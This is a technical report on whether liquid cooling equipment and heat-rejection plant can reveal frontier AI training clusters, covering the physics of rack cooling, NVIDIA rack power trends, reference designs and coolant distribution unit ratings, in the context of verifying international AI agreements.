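# Liquid cooling equipment as a way to tell AI training clusters from ordinary data centers

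## How data centers shed heat, and how an indicator is judged

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses many computers, along with the power supply, cooling, network links and security they need. The computers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall, and nearly all the electricity a rack draws becomes heat. Operators mostly keep their halls between 18 and 27°C because hotter air wears out the hardware and can start fires, according to *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the industry (Pilz and Heim, 2023).

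Racks for artificial intelligence (AI) put out far more heat than most. They hold accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The newest racks run so hot that their owners pipe liquid to every chip, using pumps, plates and pipes that somebody has to order, ship and install. Governments and researchers would like to know where companies and states keep their frontier training clusters, which are groups of linked accelerators large enough to train one of the most capable AI models of their time. Some have asked whether the cooling equipment could reveal such a site. But every data center needs some kind of cooling, and so do hospitals and hotels. How much the equipment reveals depends first on which part of the cooling system it belongs to.

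### Two paths from the chip to the outdoor air

In an air-cooled hall, heat leaves each processor through a heat sink, a finned block of metal that sits on the chip. Fans in the server blow room air across the fins. The warmed air comes out at the back of the rack and returns to an air handler, a large cabinet of fans and coils, where cold water in the coils absorbs the heat. Pumps send this water to a machine that releases the heat outdoors, and the water comes back cold. Small rooms often use air conditioners that instead carry the heat in refrigerant straight to a condenser outside.

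Direct-to-chip cooling replaces the first part of that route. A metal cold plate takes the place of the heat sink, and coolant flowing through it picks up the heat. Hoses carry the warm coolant to the rack's manifold, a pipe with a branch for each server, and from there it flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). Schulz and Ye describe this unit in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*, written for customers of Equinix, a company that rents out data center space. Coolant passes along one side of a plate heat exchanger and the building's water along the other, so heat crosses the plates without the liquids mixing. Pumps return the cooled coolant to the racks, filters keep it clean, and sensors measure its temperature and pressure. The building's water carries the heat outdoors, as in an air-cooled hall.

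The two paths therefore share their last stretch. They also overlap indoors, because power supplies and other lesser components in a direct-to-chip rack often still release heat into the room, so the hall keeps some air handlers. One type of CDU has no connection to the building's water and blows the coolant's heat into the room, where the air handlers remove it. With this type, an owner can run liquid-cooled racks without changing the plant outside.

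Data centers release heat outdoors using chillers, cooling towers, and dry coolers. A chiller uses refrigeration to cool the building's water below the temperature that outdoor air alone would allow. An air-cooled chiller sheds the heat by blowing outdoor air over its coils, while a water-cooled chiller transfers it to a separate water loop that runs to a cooling tower. The tower exposes this warm water to outdoor air, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. A dry cooler works much like a car radiator, using fans and finned coils to cool water with outdoor air, without refrigeration or evaporation.

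Two other techniques bring liquid close to the servers without cold plates. A rear-door heat exchanger is a water-filled coil in the back door of a rack. Air still cools the servers, but the coil absorbs heat from their exhaust before the air enters the room. Immersion cooling puts whole servers into a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity.

Cooling chips with liquid also changes the equipment a site needs outdoors. Cold plates work with warmer water than air handlers do, and NVIDIA, which sells liquid-cooled systems, says this can reduce or remove the need for chillers in a wide range of climates. If so, a liquid-cooled AI site in a cool region might have fewer chillers than an older air-cooled site of the same power, and use dry coolers instead.

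### Rack-side liquid equipment and heat-rejection plant

"Cooling equipment" covers two kinds of evidence, and an analyst who treats them as one will make mistakes. Rack-side liquid equipment consists of coolant distribution units (CDUs), cold plates, manifolds and hoses. It sits indoors, and owners have little reason to buy it unless they run dense racks or expect to. Heat-rejection plant consists of chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers. Most of it stands outdoors or on the roof because it must release hot air or water vapor into the atmosphere, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains.

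The amount of heat-rejection equipment a data center needs depends on its total heat output, and hardly at all on the power of each rack. A hall with 3,000 racks at 10 kilowatts each and a hall with 300 racks at 100 kilowatts each both put out 30 megawatts of heat, so both need outdoor equipment to match, but only the second needs liquid cooling at the chip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* takes its sample images of chillers both from buildings that rent space to many customers (Digital Realty's in Chicago and Equinix's in Slough, near London) and from Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, which Epoch AI counts among the candidates for the world's first gigawatt-scale AI data center.

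Buildings unrelated to the data center industry also use chillers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites US survey data in which 3% of commercial buildings, with 19% of commercial floor space, have central chillers. It lists hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices among the places that use the same air-cooled models as a small data center.

Heat-rejection equipment is usually visible from outside, but there are exceptions. Water-cooled chillers generally sit indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and only their cooling towers are visible outside. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as racks grow denser.

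A different weakness of rack-side equipment is that its buyer may not own the chips. When a company rents space for its servers, it buys the servers with their cold plates, while the landlord supplies the CDUs and the piping up to the rack. Schulz and Ye suggest the quick-release coupling on the hose as the natural boundary between the tenant's equipment and the landlord's. They add that Equinix now builds liquid cooling into its new data centers by default. A landlord can therefore order CDUs before any customer has brought in accelerators, and the order does not identify the future customers.

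### The facilities to be told apart

The buildings that might show up in a search for frontier training clusters fall into six classes.

| Class | What it does | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training cluster | Trains one of the most capable AI models of its time | Very many, closely linked |
| Inference site | Runs finished models to answer users' requests | Many, often of the same type |
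| Conventional cloud data center | Rents out general-purpose servers and storage | Few, or confined to some halls |
| Enterprise data center | Runs one organization's own systems | Usually few |
| Scientific supercomputer | Simulates weather, materials, nuclear physics and the like | Often many, for simulation as well as AI |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Runs repetitive calculations to earn digital currency | Usually none; most use single-purpose mining chips |

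A single campus may hold several of the types in the table, so Pilz and Heim judged it infeasible to divide the industry into AI and non-AI parts. They classify data centers by ownership instead, and their categories don't match the table's. An enterprise data center, in their sense, belongs to the organization whose hardware it hosts, so the term covers the giant campuses of cloud companies as well as a bank's server building. A colocation data center hosts other companies' hardware for rent. They roughly estimate that enterprise sites host 50 to 70% of all hardware, and most are small, typically about a tenth the size of a colocation site.

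In 2023, Pilz and Heim also found it hard to tell AI clusters from general-purpose ones without knowing the hardware, since both used similar buildings and comparable servers. NVIDIA's later GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 linked GPUs sold as one system, is easy to distinguish from a row of web servers, at least from inside the hall. Their observation that operators typically use the same clusters for training and inference has held up better. NVIDIA markets even the GB200 NVL72, the rack that most obviously calls for CDUs, for inference with very large language models.

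An analyst looking at a suspicious building wants to know whether it holds accelerators, how many it holds, which affects whether they could train a frontier model, and whether they are training models or serving them. Rack-side liquid equipment bears directly on the first question. Heat-rejection plant helps with the second, because its capacity limits the power that the computers can draw. Neither has an obvious bearing on the third, since a chip gives off heat in the same way whatever the model is doing. Cooling also doesn't settle who is behind the work. Even where Epoch AI has a full picture of a site, it sometimes cannot learn which company uses the chips, or what share of them.

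The US Energy Information Administration, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. The largest had a capacity of 500 megawatts. Like data centers, these sites run day and night at a steady load and have to get rid of the heat they produce.

### Sensitivity, false positive rate and likelihood ratio

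The following example illustrates the three quantities that describe how good an indicator is. On a street of 100 households, 20 own a dog, and a shopkeeper knows only what each household buys. Over a year, 16 of the 20 dog-owning households buy a dog lead, as do 4 of the other 80, perhaps for a relative's dog.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that show the indicator, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of all other cases that show it too, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

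likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ false positive rate = 80% ÷ 5% = 16

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the indicator multiplies the odds. Before looking at the till, the shopkeeper should put the odds that a household owns a dog at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. If the household buys a lead, the odds are multiplied by 16 and become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Counting households gives the same answer, since 20 bought a lead and 16 of those own a dog.

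Suppose that 18 of the 20 dog owners buy a rubber ball, and so do 60 of the 80 other households, because children like them. Sensitivity is 90%, higher than for leads, but the false positive rate is 75%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Learning that a household bought a ball raises the probability that it has a dog from 20% to about 23%. An indicator present in nearly every true case can still be close to worthless if it is also present in most other cases, and this is the danger with chillers.

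The starting odds matter just as much. On a street where only 2 households in 100 own a dog, a lead purchase with the same likelihood ratio of 16 raises the odds of owning one from 2:98 to 32:98, so only about one lead buyer in four has a dog. Frontier training clusters are rare among the world's data centers, so the second street is the closer comparison.

The absence of an indicator can also be evidence. On the first street, 4 of the 80 households that bought no dog lead own a dog, so not buying one lowers the probability that a household owns a dog from 20% to 5%.

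The false positive rate means little until the analyst says which other cases are in the comparison. Epoch AI names three features that together separate data centers from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI when they call cooling the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings, which can mislead readers trying to find AI sites. A row of chillers beside the wall is strong evidence that a building is a data center rather than a warehouse, but it may be worth almost nothing for telling an AI cluster from a cloud company's campus of the same power, because the campus also has chillers, generators and a substation.

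Sensitivity similarly varies with site size. Koopmanschap and Barten report on a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to find data centers in satellite images. It detected every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites is a small sample, but a single average over both groups would have hidden the difference.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that liquid cooling could reveal an AI site comes from research on how states might verify agreements about AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that inspectors should track AI chips from the factory onward rather than count on finding secret data centers. They mention in passing that some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, "which might be distinct".

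They then took much of this back. Some versions of the H100, NVIDIA's main accelerator of the time, are air-cooled, and they thought it plausible that other high-performance chips would be too, which lowers the indicator's sensitivity. They granted that an AI site's cooling, whether air or liquid, might stand out from that of other data centers, but expected that a state could hide the difference fairly easily. They also cited a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, so any search that begins with data centers in general starts with poor odds of finding an AI site. That share has probably fallen since.

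Much of this depends on the opponent they assumed, a state that secretly breaks an agreement and spreads one training run over many sites of about 5,000 chips, with each site drawing some 6 megawatts. They were far less pessimistic about a single site with 100,000 H100s, which they called large and likely detectable. Their doubts therefore apply most to small hidden sites, and much less to a company that openly builds a huge cluster but declines to say what it is for.

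*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks et al., 2025) proposes that statements and documents from data center suppliers could help to find hidden sites. Missing equipment can also be evidence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises exporters on spotting buyers who mean to pass restricted chips on to someone else. One of its warning signs is a data center that cannot affirm that it has the power, space and cooling capacity to run the chips it has ordered, since a buyer that cannot cool the servers probably intends to send them elsewhere.

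## Why dense accelerator racks need liquid

Engineers calculate how much coolant a rack needs with the same equation they use for car radiators. A fluid warms up as it flows through the rack, and the heat it takes away each second is

heat removed = density × heat capacity × volume flow × temperature rise

Density is the mass of one cubic meter of the fluid, and heat capacity is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree. Volume flow is the number of cubic meters that pass through the rack each second. The temperature rise is how much warmer the fluid is when it leaves the rack than when it enters, in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

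Air at room temperature has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter and a heat capacity of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per kelvin, so a cubic meter of air absorbs about 18 kilojoules when it warms by 15 K. A rack that draws 10 kilowatts gives off 10 kilojoules of heat every second, so it needs 10 ÷ 18, or about 0.55, cubic meters of air per second. Epoch AI gives 10 kilowatts as a common figure for racks in data centers that don't run AI. Rahkonen (2025), in *AI and cooling*, written for the Uptime Institute, puts the vast majority of racks well below that.

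Accelerator racks draw much more power than ordinary server racks. NVIDIA's DGX H100 is an air-cooled server with eight H100 GPUs and a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* recommends four per rack, for a maximum of 40.8 kilowatts. The GB200 NVL72 draws about 120 kilowatts according to *Hardware*, NVIDIA's guide to the system, and 132 kilowatts according to HPE, which sells it.

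| Rack | Heat | Air at a 15 K rise | Water at a 10 K rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 10 kW | 0.55 m³/s | 0.24 kg/s |
| Four DGX H100 servers | 40.8 kW | 2.3 m³/s | 1.0 kg/s |
| GB200 NVL72 (NVIDIA) | 120 kW | 6.6 m³/s | 2.9 kg/s |
| GB200 NVL72 (HPE) | 132 kW | 7.3 m³/s | 3.2 kg/s |

Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same temperature rise. Cooling the HPE rack would take 7,300 liters of air per second, or a little over 3 liters of water per second.

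The 15 K figure is an assumption, but NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 server imply a similar rise. NVIDIA asks for at least 4.445 cubic meters of air per minute per kilowatt, which gives a rise of about 11 K. Its description of the server lists an airflow of 1,105 cubic feet (31 cubic meters) per minute with the fans at 80%, which gives a rise of about 16 K at maximum power.

### Where air cooling runs out

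According to the equation, air could cool a 132-kilowatt rack if more of it flowed through the rack or if it started out colder. NVIDIA, which sells the liquid-cooled alternative, says that at 120 kilowatts the air would have to be below freezing or move at near-gale speed.

The claim about freezing is roughly right. Suppose a 40.8-kilowatt rack takes in air at 27°C and blows it out at 42°C. Removing 120 kilowatts with the same airflow would warm the air by 44 K, so it would have to enter at about −2°C to leave at 42°C. The claim about speed depends on how much of the rack's front is open. Spread over a front 0.6 meters wide and 2.2 meters tall, 6.6 cubic meters of air per second moves at only 5 meters per second. A near gale begins at about 14 meters per second. To reach that speed, the air would have to pass through roughly a third of the front, which is plausible in a rack full of chips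 and cables.

Fan power and noise limit air cooling well before that point. In a given server, fan power grows with roughly the cube of the airflow, so tripling the airflow takes about 27 times the power. More airflow also makes more noise. A single DGX H100 has a sound power level of 97 decibels at 25°C, and NVIDIA tells staff to wear protective equipment near it.

Rahkonen gives the range in which owners typically use each method:

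| Cooling method | Typical rack power |
|---|---|
| Air handlers at the edge of the room | Up to 20–25 kW (10–15 kW in older systems) |
| Air coolers between the racks, or coils in their rear doors | Up to 50 kW |
| Cold plates, with a CDU beside the rack that blows the heat into the room | 40–70 kW |
| Cold plates, with a CDU that passes the heat to the building's water | Above 50 kW |
| Liquid for nearly all components | From about 150 kW |

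He offers these as guidelines and acknowledges that a favorable site may exceed them. Together they put the practical ceiling for air cooling at about 50 kilowatts per rack, or about 25 if the hall has only ordinary air handlers. NVIDIA's recommended H100 rack falls between these limits. Its owner can keep air cooling, but may have to add rear-door coils, which need water pipes to every rack, or put fewer servers in each rack.

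Rahkonen also writes that owners typically start to consider liquid cooling once a processor's rated heat output passes 300 watts. H100s run well above that and still come in air-cooled servers, so air cooling remains possible far past the threshold.

Cold plates still leave some heat for the room's air to remove. In HPE's figures for the GB200 rack, liquid removes 115 of the 132 kilowatts and air removes the other 17, which is more than most ordinary racks give off in total. Rahkonen estimated that cold plates might capture only 70% of the heat from a 130-kilowatt NVIDIA rack, leaving 39 kilowatts that would require rear-door coils, but the makers' own figures are the better guide to these particular racks.

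For sites that can't connect the racks to the building's water, Supermicro, another server maker, lists 180- and 240-kilowatt units that release the GB200 NVL72's heat into the room. The larger one could serve a full rack with capacity to spare. But removing 132 kilowatts with a 15 K rise in air temperature still takes 7.3 cubic meters of air per second. The units pass that air through a large coil beside the rack instead of through the cramped rack itself.

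### Why builders pack the chips so closely

An owner could avoid the problem by spreading the chips over more racks. NVIDIA's guide for the H100 shows a block of 32 servers in 8 racks at four per rack, 16 racks at two, or 32 racks at one. The block draws 326.4 kilowatts in every case, but the power per rack falls from 40.8 to 20.4 to 10.2 kilowatts. According to NVIDIA, an owner with too little cooling needs more floor space.

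Builders accept dense racks because of how accelerators exchange data. To train a large model, engineers divide the calculation among many chips, and each chip repeatedly needs partial results from the others. In the GB200 NVL72, copper cables at the back of the rack link all 72 GPUs through a set of switches, a system NVIDIA calls NVLink. Each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others, counting both directions. Its connection to the network outside the rack runs at 400 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes per second counted the same way, which is one eighteenth as fast.

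The copper cables are passive, with no electronics to boost the signal. That saves power and money, but at these speeds the signal fades within a few meters, so the 72 GPUs have to sit very close together. According to Rahkonen, this close coupling is the main reason rack power has risen.

Even so, NVIDIA chose to put 72 GPUs in one rack. It also worked on a version that spread them over two adjacent racks but halted it, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, as reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server*. If each rack drew half of the 132 kilowatts, its 66 kilowatts would still be above Rahkonen's ceiling for air cooling.

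Two developments could ease the pressure to pack chips closely together. Rahkonen points to training methods that tolerate slower communication between chips, which would let builders spread the chips out. The other development is faster optical links, which carry data much farther than copper. NVIDIA now builds optical parts into some of its network switches, and chuanli11 (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, repeats the company's claim that this makes the network five times more power-efficient. These switches connect racks to one another, so they don't replace the copper inside the rack, but they make moving data between racks more efficient. The gap between bandwidth inside and outside the rack is already narrower in NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. A June 2026 NVIDIA datasheet lists 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU inside the rack and 0.4 outside it, a ratio of 9 to 1, compared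 with 18 to 1 for the GB200.

For now, chip designers are still moving toward dense racks. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists rival systems from Amazon and AMD that are designed as whole racks, and notes that Google's TPUs worked at rack scale before the GB200 did. Cable length also limits how far servers can be spread out. NVIDIA's H100 design limits the InfiniBand cables that link servers to 50 meters, and a hall with one server per rack reaches that limit quickly.

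### Power per chip and per rack in 2026 and after

NVIDIA's racks have drawn more power with each generation. The table's figure for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA describes as in full production, is an estimate. The last column divides the rack's power by its number of GPUs, so it also counts the power used by processors, switches and other parts.

| Rack | GPUs | Rack power | Power per GPU |
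|---|---|---|---|
| Four DGX H100 servers | 32 | 40.8 kW | 1.3 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 120–135 kW | 1.7–1.9 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 132–140 kW | 1.8–1.9 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 190–230 kW (estimate) | 2.6–3.2 kW |

HPE reports that liquid removes about 90% of the heat from its GB300 rack. Lenovo reports a similar split for its version, with 118 kilowatts going to liquid and 18 to air. Each GPU produces 1,400 watts of that heat, according to RDP, which is a weaker source because it is a reseller.

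The power figures for Vera Rubin are less certain. In its June datasheet, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU for a smaller, four-GPU version of the system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports that the rating was raised to 2,300 watts, which NVIDIA has not confirmed. Spheron, a cloud company, points out that NVIDIA publishes no power figure for the whole rack, and that the widely repeated figures of 190 and 230 kilowatts, for two operating modes, both come from Ming-Chi Kuo. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, from the server maker 2CRSi, gives the same range, which adds little if it also comes from Kuo. In *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. That figure is more useful because Supermicro has to make the equipment work.

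NVIDIA's plans for whole sites suggest a lower figure in practice. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including the rest of the site's equipment. That comes to 180 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack, so the racks would presumably run below full power. Supermicro allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 GPUs, or 4.3 kilowatts each. An analyst estimating the number of Rubin GPUs at a site from its power alone could be wrong by a factor of 1.7, depending on whose design the owner followed.

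Cooling a 227-kilowatt rack would take 12.5 cubic meters of air per second or 5.4 kilograms of water per second. NVIDIA no longer uses air to cool these racks. Their trays have no fans, liquid removes all the heat, and the water can enter at 45°C.

The same change has reached smaller servers. NVIDIA also sells Rubin GPUs in groups of eight, without the rack-wide copper network. According to 2CRSi, such a server draws about 24 kilowatts in a case 2 rack units (about 9 centimeters) high and requires liquid cooling. The air-cooled DGX H100 spreads 10.2 kilowatts over 8 rack units. Supermicro says Vera Rubin systems "will be fully liquid-cooled from this generation forward". If so, buyers of NVIDIA's newest GPUs can no longer choose air cooling, however the racks are arranged, while buyers of older GPUs still can.

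At its 2025 conference, NVIDIA showed a mock-up of a higher-power rack called Kyber, planned for the second half of 2027 with its Rubin Ultra GPUs. It would draw up to 600 kilowatts, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* gives the same power and a count of 576 GPU dies, the separate pieces of silicon that make up the processors. That is about 1 kilowatt per die, including the power used by the rest of the rack. Neither source is first-hand, and NVIDIA may have changed its plans since 2025. Cooling a 600-kilowatt rack would take 33 cubic meters of air or 14 kilograms of water per second.

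### An experiment with air and liquid on the same chip

The H100 is a useful test of how much the choice between air and liquid cooling matters, because owners can use either. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared two servers with eight H100s each. One had cold plates on its GPUs and CPUs, and four fans for the remaining parts. The other had eight fans and no cold plates, and a rear-door coil cooled its exhaust. Both used the same 20°C chilled water in a room at 21–22°C.

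Latif and colleagues first ran a stress test that kept every GPU fully busy for two hours. The GPUs stayed at 41–50°C with liquid cooling and reached 54–72°C with air cooling. The liquid-cooled server drew 6.99 kilowatts and the air-cooled one 8.16, yet the liquid-cooled GPUs did about 17% more calculations per second. The researchers think the cooler chips could hold higher clock speeds, but they didn't record clock speeds to confirm this.

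The speed advantage nearly disappeared in realistic work. The team fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and trained three models that interpret video. On average across the eight models, the liquid-cooled server did 0.3% more calculations per second and finished 1.4% sooner. The team ran each combination only once and advises caution about differences below 1%.

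The power saving is better supported. The liquid-cooled server drew 980 watts less on average than the air-cooled one, a saving of about 16%. The saving was 1,084 to 1,244 watts for the language models and 85 to 1,508 watts for the video models. The GPUs accounted for only 148 watts of the average saving, and the paper attributes most of the rest to the fans. The liquid-cooled server's CPUs had a rated power 80 watts higher, which probably reduced the measured saving.

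The researchers metered only the servers, not the pumps and chillers that took over some of the fans' work. They believe a full count would favor liquid even more. The lead author is an executive at Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment, though the paper is peer-reviewed and states its limits.

Liquid cooling was therefore useful but not essential for owners of H100s. Across 100,000 GPUs, saving 980 watts per server would cut power use by about 12 megawatts, which is a good reason to install cold plates. But an owner who kept air cooling would have lost almost no training speed, if these results hold for larger jobs. That is uncertain, because Latif and colleagues tested single servers and did not train a language model from scratch.

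NVIDIA tells planners that H100 servers run at or near peak when doing AI work, but the air-cooled server in the experiment drew 6.1 to 6.6 kilowatts with the language models and 8.16 in the stress test. Four of them would give off about 25 to 33 kilowatts, so a rack rated at 40.8 kilowatts, which seems too hot for ordinary air handlers, may in practice come close to what they can manage, though planners still have to allow for the maximum.

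### From heat back to purpose

The heat equation implies that a rack drawing 132 kilowatts almost certainly has liquid-cooled chips. Analysts usually need to reason the other way, from a purchase of liquid cooling equipment to the racks and then to their use, and the equation supports those inferences much less strongly.

Dense racks existed before large AI models. Rahkonen notes that engineers built supercomputers with cold plates on nearly every component before AI racks needed them, and that one HPE design can remove all of its computers' heat with liquid. Some cryptocurrency miners also submerge their machines in tanks of coolant. Liquid cooling equipment is therefore weak evidence of an AI cluster. Its absence is also weak evidence against one, at least for older chips, because an owner with enough floor space can run any number of H100s without it at 10 to 40 kilowatts per rack.

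Chips give off heat in the same way in training and inference, so liquid cooling could be linked to training only through what owners choose to buy. In February 2025, Rahkonen expected many smaller inference sites and companies' own AI systems to keep using rear-door coils or coolers between the racks. If that had lasted, liquid cooling would have been at least weak evidence of training. The Rubin servers weaken the link because they are liquid-only, so even a company that buys them just to serve a chatbot has to install cold plates. For NVIDIA hardware, liquid cooling is becoming a better indicator of how new the chips are than of whether they are used for training.

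## Equipment lists for AI and conventional designs compared

Companies that sell power and cooling equipment publish reference designs, which are complete plans for a data hall, covering its layout, schematics and parts. Carlini and Torell, in *AI Reference Designs to Enable Adoption* (2024), a brief from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, say that customers mostly use these plans as a starting point. A reference design is therefore poor evidence of what a particular owner bought, but better evidence of which parts a given kind of rack requires. Schneider Electric publishes plans for both AI halls and ordinary ones, so an analyst can compare them part by part.

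### Three halls of similar power

Schneider Electric's *Reference Design 65*, from 2018, describes an ordinary hall for colocation customers. The company's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 109* describes a hall for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks. *6x 1.2MW NVIDIA DGX SuperPODs*, from its competitor Vertiv, describes a hall with the same number of GB200 racks. The table gives each hall's IT power, which is the power the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and electrical losses.

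| | Ordinary hall, Schneider Electric | GB200 hall, Schneider Electric | GB200 hall, Vertiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 5.2 MW | 7.4 MW | 6.9 MW |
| Racks | 864 at 6 kW | 48 at 132 kW, 48 at 22 kW | 48 at 130 kW, 48 at 14 kW |
| Share of heat that coolant removes at the chip | None | 75% | 72% |
| CDUs | None | 9 | 12 |
| Indoor air units | 56 air handlers | 6 fan walls | 12 air handlers |
| Outdoor plant | 20 chillers | Dry coolers and chillers | 8 chillers |
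| Buffer tanks | 117 m³ | 57 m³ | None listed |

A fan wall is a bank of large fans and water coils along one side of a hall. The dry coolers in Schneider Electric's GB200 hall have "adiabatic assist", which evaporates water on hot days to cool the outdoor air before it reaches the coils. The chillers in the ordinary hall and in Vertiv's have free cooling, which uses outdoor air instead of the compressors when the weather is cold enough.

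Inside, the GB200 halls look very different from the ordinary one. Schneider Electric's GB200 hall has 14.5 kilowatts per square meter of IT floor, and its ordinary hall has 1.6. Outdoors, the differences are smaller and less consistent. Vertiv's AI hall has the same type of outdoor equipment as the ordinary hall, while Schneider Electric's GB200 hall has a different type.

Both GB200 halls also use a fair amount of ordinary air cooling. Like HPE, Schneider Electric expects coolant to take 87% of the heat from each 132-kilowatt rack and leave 17 kilowatts to the room. The 48 networking racks have no cold plates, so they release all their heat into the room. Together, the dense racks and networking racks add about 1.9 megawatts to the room, as much as 310 ordinary racks at 6 kilowatts each. Vertiv expects coolant to take only 80% of the heat from the same type of dense rack. In the smaller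 prefabricated hall in Vertiv's *1.2 MW NVIDIA Blackwell DGX SuperPODs*, coolant takes 76% of the total heat. About a quarter of the heat in a GB200 hall therefore leaves through air cooling, as it would in any other data center.

The designs differ partly because of their age. The ordinary hall from 2018 supplies its air handlers with water at 15°C. Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100*, a newer plan that mixes ordinary 12-kilowatt racks with AI racks, uses 20°C water for its air units. An owner building an ordinary hall today, with no accelerators, might well choose the warmer water because it allows more free cooling.

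### The parts one by one

The next table sorts the parts by whether they separate the two kinds of hall. It compares direct-to-chip AI halls with ordinary air-cooled halls.

| Part | Ordinary hall | Liquid-cooled AI hall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plates | None | On the accelerators and other hot chips | Only in dense designs |
| Manifolds and hoses | None | In every dense rack | Only in dense designs |
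| CDUs | None | At least one for every 12 dense racks, usually more | Only in dense designs |
| Pipework from CDUs to racks | None | Along every row of dense racks | Only in dense designs |
| Pumps | For the building's water | Also inside every CDU, with battery backup | In both, different specification |
| Buffer tanks | About 23 m³ per MW | About 8 m³ per MW | In both, different specification |
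| Air handlers or fan walls | Remove all the heat | Remove about a quarter of it | In both, different specification |
| Chillers | Supply water at 15–20°C | Supply water at 20–31°C, or cover only part of the heat | In both, different specification |
| Cooling towers | With water-cooled chillers | With water-cooled chillers | Alike in both |
| Dry coolers | Possible, but little use for cold water | Useful in most climates | In both, more often in dense designs |

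The first four rows list the rack-side liquid equipment. The owner of the hall seldom buys cold plates or manifolds separately, because cold plates arrive inside the servers and a GB200 rack comes with its manifold. An analyst looking for cooling purchases will therefore mostly find CDUs and pipework.

Schulz and Ye point out that an air-cooled hall can share its cold air among all racks, while a pipe limits the flow to the racks on its loop, so operators have to choose a diameter that allows for future racks. They also describe a branch to each rack with its own control valve, temperature sensor and flow sensor. A drawing of these branches shows the number of dense racks, and the pipe diameter gives an upper limit on their heat, though the racks installed in the first years may produce far less.

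The main difference between the pumps is their backup power. The ordinary hall of 2018 has no batteries for its cooling system, and its buffer tanks store enough cold water for five minutes while the generators start and the chillers recover. Schneider Electric's GB200 hall also has five-minute tanks, but a 200-kilowatt battery system keeps the CDUs and the building's water pumps running, because cold plates need a continuous flow of coolant. Vertiv also gives its cooling loops batteries. The difference is small, however, because the chilled-water pumps in Schneider Electric's mixed hall have battery power too, and they also serve ordinary racks.

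The AI hall needs less stored water per megawatt partly because each liter absorbs more heat. Water warms by about 6 K in the ordinary hall before it returns to the chillers, and by 10 K in the GB200 hall. A large buffer tank outside a data center is therefore not a sign of AI, and a small one is only weak evidence, because an owner can also save space by accepting a shorter reserve.

### Coolant distribution units and their ratings

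A CDU's capacity depends on its operating temperatures. Trane (2026), which makes both chillers and CDUs, sells a "1 MW" unit that moves at most 1,500 liters of coolant a minute. It removes 1,004 kilowatts if the coolant warms by 10 K in the racks, 1,202 kilowatts at 12 K and 1,350 kilowatts at 13 K. All three figures assume an approach temperature of 4 K, meaning that the coolant leaves the unit 4 K warmer than the building's water enters it. A wider approach also raises the capacity.

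| CDU | Rated capacity | Conditions in the data sheet | GB200 or GB300 racks per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nVent RackChiller CDU800 | 575 kW | Building water at 41°C, coolant at 45°C | 5 |
| Trane 1 MW | 1,004–1,350 kW | 4 K approach | Not given |
| Supermicro in-row unit | Up to 1,800 kW | Building water up to 40°C | Not given |
| CoolIT CHx2000 | 2,000 kW | 5 K approach | 12 |

CoolIT Systems' *CHx2000 CDU* lists a flow of 2,550 liters a minute on the building side and 2,400 on the rack side for the largest unit in the table. In the current catalogue, CoolIT Systems' *CoolIT CHx 2000* lists 12 GB300 racks per unit. Coolant removes about 118 kilowatts from each of these racks, so the unit could handle the heat from 16 or 17 of them. The lower number presumably leaves a margin for flow and pressure. nVent's sheet leaves no such margin. It lists 575 kilowatts for five GB200 racks, or 115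 each, which matches HPE's figure for the heat that liquid removes from a rack.

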